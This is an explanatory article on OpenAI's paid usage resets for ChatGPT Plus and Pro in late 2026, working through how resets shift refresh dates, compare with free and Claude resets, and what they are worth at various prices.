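OpenAI sells resets only for personal Plus and Pro accounts, not on the Free, Go, Business, Enterprise or Edu plans. Go and Business subscribers can still use the free banked resets that began in June. OpenAI doesn't list the eligible billing countries or all its criteria for selecting Plus and Pro accounts, so two people on the same plan may see different options and have no way to find out why.

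Some of OpenAI's other help pages don't mention paid resets. In its guide to Codex plans, updated in early November, OpenAI tells people who reach a limit that they may be able to add credits, use an available reset, upgrade or wait. On its page about the Pro tiers, OpenAI answers "Can I buy more usage?" by mentioning only credits. These omissions are consistent with an offer that many subscribers can't see.

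An eligible subscriber can buy a reset in two ways. A banner, similar to the button that users posted in August, may appear once the weekly allowance has run out. It leads to a checkout page, and after paying, the user returns to the conversation. The desktop app's usage settings also have a "Buy an instant reset" button next to the usage meter, which appears whenever the subscriber has used any of the five-hour or weekly allowance. People who use ChatGPT on the web have to wait for the banner, since the terms describe the settings button only for the desktop app.

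A subscriber with a credit balance may pass the weekly limit without seeing the banner, because ChatGPT starts drawing on the credits. A subscriber who would rather save the credits can look for the reset button in the desktop settings. After a reset, their work draws on the weekly allowance again before using any credits.

OpenAI shows the banner only when the weekly allowance is exhausted, so reaching only the five-hour limit doesn't bring it up. OpenAI gives no further reason, but the rule keeps people from being tempted into a poor purchase. For example, a Plus subscriber whose weekly period began on Monday 7 September at 9 a.m. might start work at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and use up the five-hour allowance by 1 p.m., with 70% of the weekly allowance left. They could continue for free at 3 p.m. Buying a reset at 1 p.m. would save them two hours and add 30 percentage points to their weekly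 allowance, but they would give up the refresh due on Monday.

The formula for free resets, r/7 − q, also applies to paid resets. Here r is the number of days until the old refresh, and q is the share of the allowance left. For this subscriber, it gives 4.8/7 − 0.7, or about −0.01. Even if they always use their full allowance, they gain no usage on average, so they have bought only the two hours. They can still buy the reset through the desktop settings, where OpenAI directs people who have reached only the five-hour limit and see no banner.

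### What happens after payment

On Plus, a paid reset immediately returns both the five-hour and weekly allowances to 100%. On Pro, it restores only the weekly allowance because Pro plans are exempt from the five-hour limit. Mendes reported that exemption in August, and it was still in place when OpenAI updated its guide in late October.

The buyer can't save the reset, schedule it or delay it until the current allowance runs out, and any allowance left at purchase doesn't carry over. Somebody who buys with 30% remaining has 100% afterwards, so they have paid the full price for 70 percentage points. OpenAI tells people who want to use up their allowance to do so before buying.

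A paid reset also replaces the old refresh date. A new seven-day period starts with the buyer's first request in Work or Codex after the reset, no matter when they paid, and the next scheduled refresh comes at the end of it. A subscriber who is due a refresh on Monday morning, pays on Thursday and makes no requests until later on Monday gains nothing, because the new period starts on Monday, as it would have for free.

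The usage display may take a short time to update after a paid reset. OpenAI warns people not to buy a second reset just to check whether the first one worked. Neither the receipt nor the reset history in the desktop app shows whether a paid reset worked, because the receipt confirms only the payment and the history covers only banked resets. If the allowance hasn't come back, the buyer has to contact Support from the account used for the purchase.

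OpenAI's terms don't limit how many resets a person can buy. Someone who used up a new allowance in two days could apparently buy another reset, if the offer still appeared on their account.

### What it means to bring an allowance forward

OpenAI says that a paid reset pulls the normal weekly allowance forward and doesn't add a separate entitlement. Suppose a Plus subscriber's weekly period starts on Monday 7 September at 9 a.m. and they run out on Thursday 10 September at 3:30 p.m. They buy a reset and send their next request at 4 p.m. The table counts the weekly allowances they have received since 7 September, assuming that they start each new period as soon as they can and that OpenAI gives no free resets.

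| From | Without the purchase | With the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 7 Sept, 9 a.m. | 1 | 1 |
| Thu 10 Sept, 4 p.m. | 1 | 2 |
| Mon 14 Sept, 9 a.m. | 2 | 2 |
| Thu 17 Sept, 4 p.m. | 2 | 3 |
| Mon 21 Sept, 9 a.m. | 3 | 3 |
| Thu 24 Sept, 4 p.m. | 3 | 4 |
| Mon 28 Sept, 9 a.m. | 4 | 4 |

The two columns are equal on 14 September. The buyer received Monday's 100% allowance on Thursday and does not get another on Monday, so OpenAI's description is accurate in this sense. Buyers who expected both will be disappointed.

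A paid reset gives the buyer slightly more than an ordinary advance, such as a salary paid early. After an ordinary advance, the next payment still comes on the usual date, so the buyer would have to make Thursday's allowance last until 21 September. With a paid reset, the next refresh comes on 17 September, and every later one is also 89 hours earlier than it would have been. The buyer is therefore one allowance ahead of where they would have been from each Thursday afternoon to Monday morning, and level for the rest of the week. On average, they are just over half an allowance ahead (89 of the week's 168 hours).

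Whether this ever adds up to a whole extra allowance depends on when the subscription ends. If it ends on Wednesday 23 September, the subscriber receives three allowances with or without the purchase. If it ends on Saturday 26 September, they receive four instead of three, but have less than two days to use the last one. Someone who rarely reaches the weekly limit benefits only in the first few days, because they don't need the earlier refreshes that follow.

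A paid reset can also leave subscribers with too little allowance when they need it, as the free resets did in the summer. A subscriber who uses most of the new allowance over the weekend has little left for a large job on Monday, when they would have had 100% if they had waited instead of buying the reset.

The new date on the screen can make a reset look like a delay. Our buyer sees the next refresh move from 14 to 17 September. In the forum thread *Weekly usage Resets Aug 11 (after banked reset)*, a user who had just applied their last banked reset saw the date jump from 8 to 11 August and asked what was wrong. Another member replied that a reset gives you seven fresh days. If the new period ended on 11 August, it had begun on 4 August, so the allowance due on the 8th had come four days early, and later ones would also come four days early. The user answered that they understood how it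 worked but were complaining that OpenAI's documentation didn't clearly explain the effect on the date. For paid resets, OpenAI put the rule near the top of the terms, under the word "Important".

### Paid resets, free resets and credits

The next table compares the four ways to get more usage before the scheduled refresh. The credit details come from OpenAI's credits page, which it updated in late November.

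| | Paid reset | Banked reset | Global reset | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Price at checkout; $8 on Plus in August | Free | Free | About $0.04 each |
| Timing | Immediately after payment | When the owner chooses, below a usage threshold | When OpenAI applies it | Automatically, once the allowance runs out |
| Next weekly refresh | Seven days after the first request | Moves if the reset restarts the weekly period | Can move | No change |
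| Expiry | No saving for later; the new allowance lasts for its own weekly period | Date shown in the account, often 30 days after receipt | No saving for later | 12 months, or 180 days for purchases in Japan after 13 November 2026 |
| Refunds | Generally none | No replacement or compensation | No compensation | Only where law or contract requires it, or for approved exceptions |

The approved exceptions for credits include a verified billing error, unauthorized use and a confirmed failure of OpenAI's service. OpenAI's terms for paid resets contain no such list. If Codex went down for a day after someone bought a reset, the buyer's seven days would presumably keep running, whereas a credit balance would remain. OpenAI has often given everyone a free reset after an outage, but it doesn't promise to.

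Banked resets come with a protection against waste that the paid terms don't include. To apply one from the usage settings, the owner must have less than 80% left of at least one allowance that the reset covers. Otherwise, they see a message that their usage doesn't need a reset right now, and the reset stays in their account. An owner can also let the assistant apply banked resets, but only when the main five-hour or weekly allowance is down to 10% or less. The button for a paid reset appears after any use, so a subscriber with 95% left can apparently pay to restore the missing 5%.

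A banked reset also does not affect an allowance that is already full. In an example from OpenAI, a subscriber's weekly period ends at noon while the five-hour period runs until 3 p.m., so after noon they have 100% of the weekly allowance left and 10% of the five-hour allowance. A banked reset would then refill the five-hour allowance without restarting the week. This subscriber could also see the button for a paid reset, because they have used part of one allowance. They would pay for a weekly reset that shortens their wait by at most three hours.

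The desktop app shows "Use reset" for a free, banked reset and "Buy an instant reset" for a paid one. Buying a reset doesn't use up the banked one, so users can pay while they still have a free reset available. For most people it makes sense to use the free one first, since it will expire anyway.

A global reset is easy to miss. A reply in the forum thread *ChatGPT Business account did not receive the Codex 8M-user hard reset* pointed out that if someone keeps working after a global reset, the new period already shows some usage by the time they look. The word "global" is misleading, because OpenAI chooses which accounts and limits each reset covers, and support won't add anyone who was left out.

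### Why two resets don't make 200%

Every reset fills the allowance to 100%, so a second one restores only what the user has consumed since the first. OpenAI gives the example of someone who applies a banked reset at 10 a.m. and uses 5% of the new allowance before a global reset arrives at 10:30. The second reset takes them from 95% to 100%, and OpenAI doesn't give the banked reset back.

Since a paid reset also refills the allowance and adds nothing on top, the same thing should happen to a buyer. Suppose the subscriber who paid on Thursday 10 September has used 30% of the new allowance by noon on Saturday, and OpenAI then resets everyone's limits. Their remaining allowance goes from 70% to 100%, while that of a subscriber who also ran out on Thursday but paid nothing goes from 0% to 100%. If both send their next request at the same time, they have the same allowance and the same refresh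 date. The buyer's only gain from the purchase is the work done with that 30% between Thursday and Saturday.

Free resets came so often in 2026 that buyers ran a real risk of paying for a reset shortly before a free one. OpenAI won't replace a free reset because another one followed it. It handles paid purchases separately, but its terms generally rule out refunds and make no exception for a buyer who could have had a free reset two days later. Anyone whose work could wait until the weekend therefore had some reason to delay buying in case a free reset came.

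### Claude's free resets

Anthropic gave Claude subscribers free resets in September and November 2026, and according to press reports these didn't change the weekly refresh date. IT之家 reported on 26 September that some Claude users had a button they could press once, until 22 October, to refresh their weekly allowance. The button also cleared the five-hour limit for anyone who had reached it. IT之家 thought Anthropic might be using the offer to promote a new model, Opus 5.5. Melablog's *L'Ai ti dice che hai finito l'uso gratuito?* explained that if a user's limit refreshes every Monday and they press the button on a Friday, the new allowance lasts only until that Monday.

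On 10 November, Anthropic announced a free reset for everyone on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans after finding that errors were making Claude count too much usage. Exame (2026) reported that the errors had affected only some users, and that Anthropic didn't disclose how many or for how long. The reset covers all models, and subscribers can use it at any time until 10 December, even if they have usage left.

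Some subscribers also got up to three resets with the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, but these restore only the part of the weekly limit that the user spent on Fable models. If someone has used 90% of their weekly limit, including 40 percentage points on Fable, the reset takes them back to 50%. It doesn't help someone who reached the limit with other models. According to Báo Mới's *Claude tặng một lượt reset toàn bộ hạn mức*, Anthropic acknowledged that the Fable reset of 9 November hadn't been enough for people who had hit the overall weekly limit, so it added the general reset.

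The refresh date probably stays the same, since the reports on the two offers agree. For November, Báo Mới attributes this rule to an Anthropic representative, and Kiến Thức also reports that the normal cycle doesn't change and that users don't receive an additional week. However, both Vietnamese outlets were covering the same announcement, so they are hardly independent sources. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* confirms that there were limited-time launch offers for Fable 5.2 but doesn't address refresh dates.

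The two columns of numbers below compare resets for the subscriber from the September calendar, who runs out at the same time in both cases. The first column repeats the paid reset, and the second shows a reset that leaves the Monday refresh in place.

| From | Refresh date moves (OpenAI) | Refresh date stays (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 7 Sept, 9 a.m. | 1 | 1 |
| Thu 10 Sept, 4 p.m. | 2 | 2 |
| Mon 14 Sept, 9 a.m. | 2 | 3 |
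| Thu 17 Sept, 4 p.m. | 3 | 3 |
| Mon 21 Sept, 9 a.m. | 3 | 4 |
| Thu 24 Sept, 4 p.m. | 4 | 4 |

Under Claude's rule, the subscriber gets one allowance on Thursday and another on Monday, a separate entitlement that OpenAI rules out. However, they lose whatever remains of Thursday's allowance on Monday morning. If they use all of it by then, they gain one whole allowance, compared with an average of 0.53 under OpenAI's rule. If they use only 30%, they gain 0.3 of an allowance, and OpenAI's rule would have given them more on average, provided that they used up every later allowance and no global reset occurred.

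Another advantage of the Claude rule is that a reset can't leave anyone with less usage. The subscriber has at least as much as before until Monday, and from then on has the same amount as they would have had without the reset. Someone who resets with 80% left wastes most of the reset but keeps the scheduled refresh. The summer's complaints about vanished refresh dates could not have arisen under this rule.

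A paid reset from OpenAI starts a new seven-day period, but it isn't much more useful than a Claude reset to a subscriber who runs out on Sunday evening, 12 hours before a refresh. Melablog notes that a Claude reset can be of little use so late in the week. With OpenAI's reset, the subscriber gets a full allowance and seven fresh days 12 hours sooner than they would have anyway. Each later refresh also comes 12 hours earlier.

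OpenAI's banked resets are free, like the other company's reset, but they normally move the date just as a paid reset does. Price therefore doesn't explain why the two companies' rules differ.

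## Prices and allowances, September to December 2026

How much work a reset restores depends on the size of the allowance and how quickly each task uses it up. OpenAI changed both between September and December 2026. It announced and then cancelled a cut to one Pro plan, doubled the allowance on other plans, corrected a metering error, and began to merge the Work and Codex allowance with ordinary chat. Plus subscribers kept the same allowance until the merger, but the price of resetting it seems to have dropped from $8 to $5.

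### GPT-6 Astra and three free resets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, according to Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026). To make up for the late launch, OpenAI gave eligible Plus, Pro and Business subscribers a banked reset that day and another on 4 September, and applied a global reset on 7 September. People who had trouble accessing Astra after the launch received nothing extra.

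Many people who could buy a reset therefore had two free ones and little reason to pay that month. Anyone who used a banked reset on the evening of 6 September got only about a day of extra work from it before the global reset.

Astra used up an allowance faster than the models before it. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how many messages a Plus subscriber can send in five hours when the agent runs on their own computer. The GPT-5.5 figure dates from June and the others from November.

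| Model | Messages per five hours on Plus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15–80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 |

By these estimates, the same reset restores about 70 times as many messages with Luna, the economical model, as with Astra. But the number of messages is a poor measure of work. OpenAI says Astra at low effort, with little reasoning before it answers, can outperform Sol at high effort. Someone who fixes a difficult bug with one Astra message may get more work out of a reset than someone who needs six Sol messages.

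### Pro 500 and the cut to Pro 200

On 29 September, at its developer conference DevDay, OpenAI introduced Pro 500, a $500 plan with 25 times the Plus allowance. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported that OpenAI also planned to halve usage on the $200 plan, now called Pro 200, from 30 October. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за $500*, the allowance would fall from 20 times that of Plus to 10 times. Subscribers would also get 100 messages a week to GPT-6 Pro, an Astra-based option in ordinary chat, down from 200. A paid reset doesn't restore those messages, which OpenAI counts separately.

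People who already had Pro 200 could keep the old allowance through 29 October. New subscribers got the smaller one immediately. (Dupple notes that OpenAI had paused new Pro 200 subscriptions earlier in September.)

OpenAI said the lower allowance reflected its "increasingly efficient models". If a task uses half as much of the allowance as before, half the allowance covers the same work. The estimates for Plus partly support this, since the top of the range doubled from 80 messages with GPT-5.5 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol. But the bottom stayed at 15, and Astra's whole range is lower than GPT-5.5's. A Pro 200 subscriber using the newest and strongest model would have had a smaller allowance and used it up faster.

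In April, Sottiaux said that the $200 plan's allowance of 20 times Plus already included a temporary doubling, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits*. The doubling had been in place since February, but OpenAI had never clearly documented it. It was due to end on 31 May, which could have reduced the plan to 10 times Plus. September's cut therefore looks like the late end of a promotion. But OpenAI had advertised "5x or 20x" on its pricing page, and subscribers who still had the larger allowance four months after the supposed end date could reasonably think they were paying for it.

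The cut would also have removed the discount for buying a large plan. Pro 200 would have gone from $10 to $20 a month per Plus-sized allowance, the same rate as Plus, Pro 100 and the new Pro 500. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, asked how long before every other AI company did the same.

Finance.ua also reported that existing Pro 200 subscribers would get a one-time $2,500 in credits, valid until the end of the year. That is more than 12 months of fees, and it would have offset much of the cut if subscribers could spend the credits on Work and Codex. On 28 October, OpenAI announced promotional API credits for eligible Pro and Business subscribers, but these are separate from the credits that extend a ChatGPT allowance. It isn't clear whether they are the credits Finance.ua described.

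Only Pro 500 subscribers had Ultrafast, a mode that gives quicker answers from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but uses the included allowance at eight times the standard rate. A subscriber who used only Ultrafast would get about 3.1 Plus allowances' worth of ordinary work from a full week (25 ÷ 8), less than a Pro 100 subscriber got at normal speed.

Finance.ua reports that Ultrafast can also generate tokens up to eight times as fast. If each token uses eight times as much allowance, the remaining allowance can fall up to 64 times as fast. An allowance that would last 40 hours of continuous generation at standard speed could run out in under 40 minutes. Real tasks would use it more slowly, because an agent also spends time running commands and waiting for results.

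### A quarter of the monthly fee

In early October, a news aggregator described a screenshot showing reset prices for all four plans: $5 on Plus, $25 on Pro 100, $50 on Pro 200 and $125 on Pro 500. The original post has not been found, and OpenAI's help pages list no prices. These figures are therefore less certain than the $8 price from August, which two Reddit users reported separately.

Each price is exactly a quarter of the plan's monthly fee, which is how Max Woolf had valued his own resets in July. The consistent ratio makes the report somewhat more believable, because someone who misread or misremembered the screenshot would be unlikely to produce four prices that fit one rule. However, someone inventing the prices might well use such a rule.

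The $8 offer cost 40% of the Plus fee, or about 12 days of the subscription. A $5 reset costs about as much as seven and a half days, close to the length of the period it restores.

The next table shows each October price divided by the size of the allowance. The figures in the last column are correct only if prices stayed the same after OpenAI increased the Pro allowances on 29 October.

| Plan | Reset price | Cost per Plus-sized allowance, early October | Same price after 29 October |
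|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Pro 100 | $25 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Pro 200, old allowance | $50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Pro 200, lower allowance | $50 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Pro 500 | $125 | $5 | $2.50 |

If the screenshot was genuine, two Pro 200 subscribers could pay the same $50 in early October and one would get twice as much usage as the other. The planned cut would have put both on the worse terms from 30 October.

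Even at $5, a paid reset could be a poor buy that month, because free resets came on nearly half of the first 13 days of Sottiaux's daily challenge. A subscriber who reached the usage limit then could expect to wait only two or three days for a free reset.

### The reversal of 29 October

OpenAI cancelled the Pro 200 cut on 29 October, the day before it was due to reach existing subscribers, so they kept their full allowance. Only people who had subscribed since 29 September and did not qualify for the old terms received half that allowance, for up to a month.

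*OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) attributed the reversal to user complaints. Sottiaux announced it on X as day 25 of his challenge, writing that OpenAI was "doubling all usage limits" for the three Pro plans and Business Premium.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI doubled only the lower Pro 200 allowance, which brought it up to the higher one. Existing subscribers who already had the higher allowance stayed at 20 times Plus and did not move to 40 times. The Pro 100 and Pro 500 allowances both doubled. The change applied automatically, and subscribers did not have to wait for their next renewal.

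Dupple reports that by October OpenAI had stopped publishing multiples such as "5x/20x" for the Pro plans. But OpenAI says Plus usage did not change, so doubling the earlier figures gives the new ones. The table shows how many Plus-sized weekly allowances one reset restores on each plan.

| Plan | Before 29 September | From 29 September | From 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pro 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
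| Pro 200, old allowance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pro 200, lower allowance | – | 10 | 20 |
| Pro 500 | – | 25 | 50 |

All three Pro plans now cost $10 a month per Plus-sized allowance, while Plus still costs $20. Upgrading from Plus to Pro 100 for an extra $80 a month now adds nine Plus-sized allowances, up from four. Of these groups, only Plus subscribers had a reset that had never restored more than one Plus-sized allowance.

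OpenAI cautions that a larger allowance doesn't guarantee twice as many completed tasks, because the number also depends on the model, task and settings. In September, it launched dots, agents that keep working between conversations, and didn't count their usage for the first month. McNeal reports that OpenAI then continued the extended limits for dots. If dots eventually draw on the ordinary Pro allowance, they could use up a subscriber's reset even when the subscriber hasn't typed anything.

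### The GPT-6.2 metering error

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. About a week later, Sottiaux announced that the company had been discounting usage of both models by mistake for most users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* reported that after the correction, users would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than in the previous week.

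After the correction, an Astra task used 1.4 times as much of the allowance as before, so a full allowance covered 1/1.4 of the former work, or about 71%. A Sol task used 1.25 times as much, so a full allowance covered 80%. For example, a Plus allowance that had been enough for ten hours of Astra work would have covered a little over seven hours of the same work after the correction, and one that had been enough for ten hours of Sol work would have covered eight.

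A paid reset lost value in the same proportion. If a Plus reset still cost $5, a subscriber would have needed $7 worth of resets to get as much Astra work as $5 had bought the week before. Anyone who had bought a reset just before the correction might still have seen 100% on their screen, but that 100% covered less than it had when they paid.

OpenAI did not charge anyone retroactively for the discounted work. Other models were unaffected, and prices for subscriptions and extra usage stayed the same, according to The Geek's *OpenAI исправила ошибку в ChatGPT. Теперь лимиты заканчиваются на 40% быстрее*. Sottiaux maintained that the new models still use an allowance more efficiently than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. If he is right, subscribers got less work from their allowance only compared with one unusually generous week, and a reset still covered more work than in October.

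As an apology, OpenAI gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers a banked reset, which they could use within a month. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar called this "pretty thin" compensation for a permanent change. A subscriber who always used a full allowance on Astra could now do 29% less work each week than in the discounted week. The free reset could add at most 71% of a discounted week's work, enough to offset the loss for no more than two and a half weeks, or four weeks for Sol users.

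But the discount was never part of the plan. Heavy Astra users had already received up to 40% more work than they were paying for, so the free reset they got when the error ended was generous compensation.

### One allowance for chat, Work and Codex

From 29 September, eligible Plus and Pro subscribers could let outside apps draw on their existing usage allowance, with a separate cap for each app. Finance.ua counted 16 participating services, including the note-taking app Notion. Connecting an app did not increase the allowance, so subscribers could run out of Codex usage partly because of work done in other apps.

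The larger change was the plan to merge Chat and Work. In early November, OpenAI updated its documentation to describe a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex on Plus, Pro and Business. Conversations with Instant, the quickest response mode, would not count toward it. On 24 November, the company began giving the combined version to a small group of Pro users to collect feedback. A wider rollout was due in December.

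TechRadar's articles disagree on how widely the single allowance had been introduced by 1 December. One, about a Plus subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, describes the single allowance as already in place on Plus, Pro and Business. *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*, from the end of November, still describes a trial among some Pro users. It tells readers they will see a slider at the top of their screens for switching between Chat and Work, but its writer was still waiting for the merged version.

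The second account is more likely to be right. It agrees with OpenAI's announced schedule and with The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*, which also limits the November rollout to a small group of Pro subscribers. The first account is based on a Reddit thread. It also gives the cost of moving from Plus to Pro as $200 a month, overlooking the $100 plan. The Plus subscriber in the thread complained that Codex and chat usage were combined, and might have received the new system early. But they were analysing data files, and if they did so in Work, the five-hour limit would have applied before the merger too. The metering correction would explain why their allowance ran out faster than usual.

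So most Plus subscribers probably still had separate allowances on 1 December, although OpenAI planned to combine them that month.

### Whether a paid reset covers the merged allowance

OpenAI has not said whether paid resets will apply to the combined usage limit that starts in December. It wrote its paid-reset terms in September, when the allowance covered only Work and Codex, and its November guide to Astra usage describes purchased resets in the same way. Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December* lists three options for people who reach the combined limit: wait, upgrade or buy credits. The list doesn't include paid resets, but this means little because OpenAI also leaves them out of other lists of options.

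With only one allowance, the simplest arrangement would be for a reset to refill all of it. The Plus subscriber in the Reddit thread applied a saved reset and saw their five-hour allowance refill. This is useful evidence only if they had the merged version, which is uncertain, and the reset was apparently free rather than paid. OpenAI could also count chat usage separately and exclude it from resets, much as Anthropic's Fable resets exclude usage of other models.

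The size of the merged allowance matters just as much. If OpenAI made it the same size as the old allowance for Work and Codex, a subscriber whose conversations with reasoning models used 30% of it each week would have only 70% left for agents, and part of any reset would go to chat too. If OpenAI instead added the old chat allowance to it, a subscriber who rarely used reasoning in chat could do more agent work per reset than before.

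The Free Press Journal reports that the news site Decrypt asked OpenAI whether subscribers would keep their combined entitlements or get less for the same price. OpenAI had not answered by the time Decrypt published. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that most users were unlikely to reach their limits more often, but a small number of heavy users might reach them sooner.

### A percentage of an unpublished amount

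OpenAI decides how much usage a plan includes, how quickly each model uses it and how much a reset costs. It does not publish the allowance in tokens. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who thinks the system is deliberately confusing, so that AI companies can gradually offer less without anyone noticing. The article doesn't go that far, but it contrasts ChatGPT with a streaming service, where subscribers have a good idea of what they are paying for.

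OpenAI's best answer is that subscribers can see their remaining allowance and the next refresh time in the settings. This is more useful than the critics allow. If a task takes the weekly allowance from 80% to 70%, it has used a tenth of the allowance, or 50 cents' worth of a $5 reset. In general, the cost of a task paid for with a reset is

reset price × share of the allowance used

and a buyer can observe both after the task. What they can't see is why the share changes. A similar task might take 14% the following week because the agent read more files, because the subscriber chose another model, or because OpenAI adjusted the rate. Token use varies so much between attempts at the same task, as Bai and colleagues found, that a 40% change in the rate could easily go unnoticed.

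When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October, a Work preset switched from GPT-6.1 Sol to Terra at a higher reasoning level for some Plus and Pro subscribers. The plans' usage limits stayed the same, but the preset could now use them up at a different rate.

OpenAI also says it will keep making its systems more efficient so that subscribers can do more with their existing plans. In September, however, it also gave greater efficiency as its reason for including less usage in Pro 200. OpenAI decides whether to use the savings to let customers do more or to lower its own costs, and without a published allowance it is hard to tell which it has done.

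Unlimited Instant chat lets a person who has used up the merged allowance on Codex keep asking ChatGPT questions, which may be enough for casual use. It does little for the subscriber quoted by TechRadar who didn't trust Instant's answers and said similar models were available free. That subscriber had no interest in Codex or agents and had paid to ask a leading model any question at any time.

OpenAI already publishes the number of credits that each model uses per million tokens, and it could express a weekly allowance in credits too. A token count alone would not solve the problem, because a million tokens cost far more with Astra than with Terra, but credits account for that difference. On credit-based plans, the desktop app can show how many credits an individual Work or Codex chat has used, where OpenAI supports the feature.

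The autumn's events offer no evidence that OpenAI secretly reduced allowances. It announced the Pro 200 cut a month before existing subscribers would be affected, and it disclosed the metering correction with a percentage for each model. But the Pro 200 dispute shows why published numbers matter. Subscribers could tell how much they would lose because news reports described a drop from 20 times the Plus allowance to 10 times. In its release notes that day, OpenAI wrote only that "included usage allowances are changing".

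## What a paid reset is worth to buyer and seller

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of the allowance, so outsiders can't say exactly what a $5 or $8 reset buys. A buyer can still work out what fraction of an allowance they gain, and two outside groups have estimated what a full allowance would cost at API list prices.

### Heavy users and people with one deadline

For someone who uses up every allowance, the average gain from a reset is r/7 − q of a weekly allowance, where r is the number of days until the scheduled refresh and q is the share of the allowance left, as in the earlier examples. If a full weekly allowance is worth A, the gain is

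A × (r/7 − q)

This assumes that the subscription has no known end date. Someone who plans to cancel soon should count the allowances on a calendar instead.

The formula also shows why a heavy user should normally run out before buying. If a subscriber has 30% left and could use it in a day, buying now wastes 0.3 of an allowance. Using the 30% first and buying tomorrow lowers r by one day, which loses 0.14 of an allowance. Waiting is better for anyone who can use the remainder in fewer than 7q days, which includes everyone who would use up a full allowance in less than a week.

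Now take a person with one deadline and light use afterwards, who has no need of the earlier refreshes that follow a purchase. If they use a share w of the restored allowance before the old refresh date, they gain

A × (w − q)

For the person with a deadline, the number of days left matters only because they need enough time to do the work. If both buyers have used up their allowance one day before it renews, the heavy user gains a seventh of an allowance on average. The person with a deadline could gain nearly all of one, if they can use it in time under the five-hour limit. Both may do the same work that day, but the heavy user will still need the allowance they would otherwise have received the next morning.

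### Two estimates of the Plus allowance

In *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026), FinOps LLM, a consultancy that audits companies' AI spending, estimated the value of a full week's allowance at list prices. Codex records the percentage of the weekly allowance used with each request. For each weekly period, the consultancy added up what its requests would have cost at that day's list prices, divided the total by the percentage points used, and multiplied by 100. If $20 of requests used 30 points, for example, a full week would be worth about $67. It excluded periods in which it had used less than 30 points.

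That gave 27 weekly periods on Plus. The median was $115 before August and $67 since then, and the last seven periods all fell between $61 and $81. The figures come from one consultancy's own tasks.

FinOps LLM also reports $640 of Codex use on Plus in August, which fits less well with the other figures. That would take nine and a half weekly allowances at $67 each, or five and a half at the older $115, but August has less than four and a half weeks. August's free resets could explain some of the difference.

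SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published the second estimate on 10 June 2026, before that summer's price cuts. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, the firm bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks until it reached each weekly limit, and priced the tokens at API rates. Usage on the $200 ChatGPT plan came to about $14,000 a month. An older rule of thumb had put the maximum for a $200 plan at about $2,000.

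CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) lists SemiAnalysis's figures for all the plans, including $700 a month for Plus, or about $160 a week. The figures for the $20, $100 and $200 ChatGPT plans exactly match the 1:5:20 ratio OpenAI advertised. Separate measurements rarely fit a ratio so exactly, so SemiAnalysis may have measured one plan and scaled the result. The same table puts Anthropic's $200 plan at four times its $100 plan, but FinOps LLM found the weekly limit was only 1.5 to 2 times as large.

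Timing explains much of the gap between SemiAnalysis's $160 and the consultancy's $67. SemiAnalysis ran its test when GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so its figure is more fairly compared with the consultancy's earlier median of $115. This reduces the ratio between the two figures from 2.4 to 1.4.

FinOps LLM attributes the 42% drop it measured to cheaper models and says OpenAI probably didn't shrink the allowance. But it wrongly lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, which are the prices of GPT-6 Sol on OpenAI's price list. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore 20% cheaper for input and a third cheaper for output, while GPT-6 Sol was 60% and two thirds cheaper. The 42% drop lies between these reductions, which is roughly what a mix of the two models would produce. If the calculation also used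 the wrong price, the $67 figure is too low.

Task length could explain the rest. For very long prompts to GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's API charges twice the usual price for input and one and a half times the usual price for output. Enterprise customers who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT don't pay that surcharge, according to OpenAI's credit rate card. If the meter on Plus also leaves out the surcharge, and GPT-5.5 had a similar one, SemiAnalysis's long tasks would have cost more at list prices than short tasks that used the same share of the allowance.

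A dollar figure can also change when the work does not. On 30 July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% and Terra by 20%, and leaving Sol's price unchanged. A subscriber who used only Luna could do the same work the next week and find their allowance "worth" about 80% less.

The lower, more recent estimate of $67 is safer to use here. Both estimates predate GPT-6.2 and the metering correction in November. Gupta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI's email about the correction contained no figures, so subscribers couldn't have used it to update the estimates.

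### The value at $8 and at $5

The table applies the heavy user's formula with A = $67 and none of the old allowance left. The last two columns subtract the August price and the less certain October price to show how much the buyer saves compared with paying list price for the same extra use.

| Days to the scheduled refresh | Extra use, at list prices | Less $8 | Less $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $57.40 | $49.40 | $52.40 |
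| 5 | $47.90 | $39.90 | $42.90 |
| 3 | $28.70 | $20.70 | $23.70 |
| 1 | $9.60 | $1.60 | $4.60 |
| Half a day | $4.80 | −$3.20 | −$0.20 |

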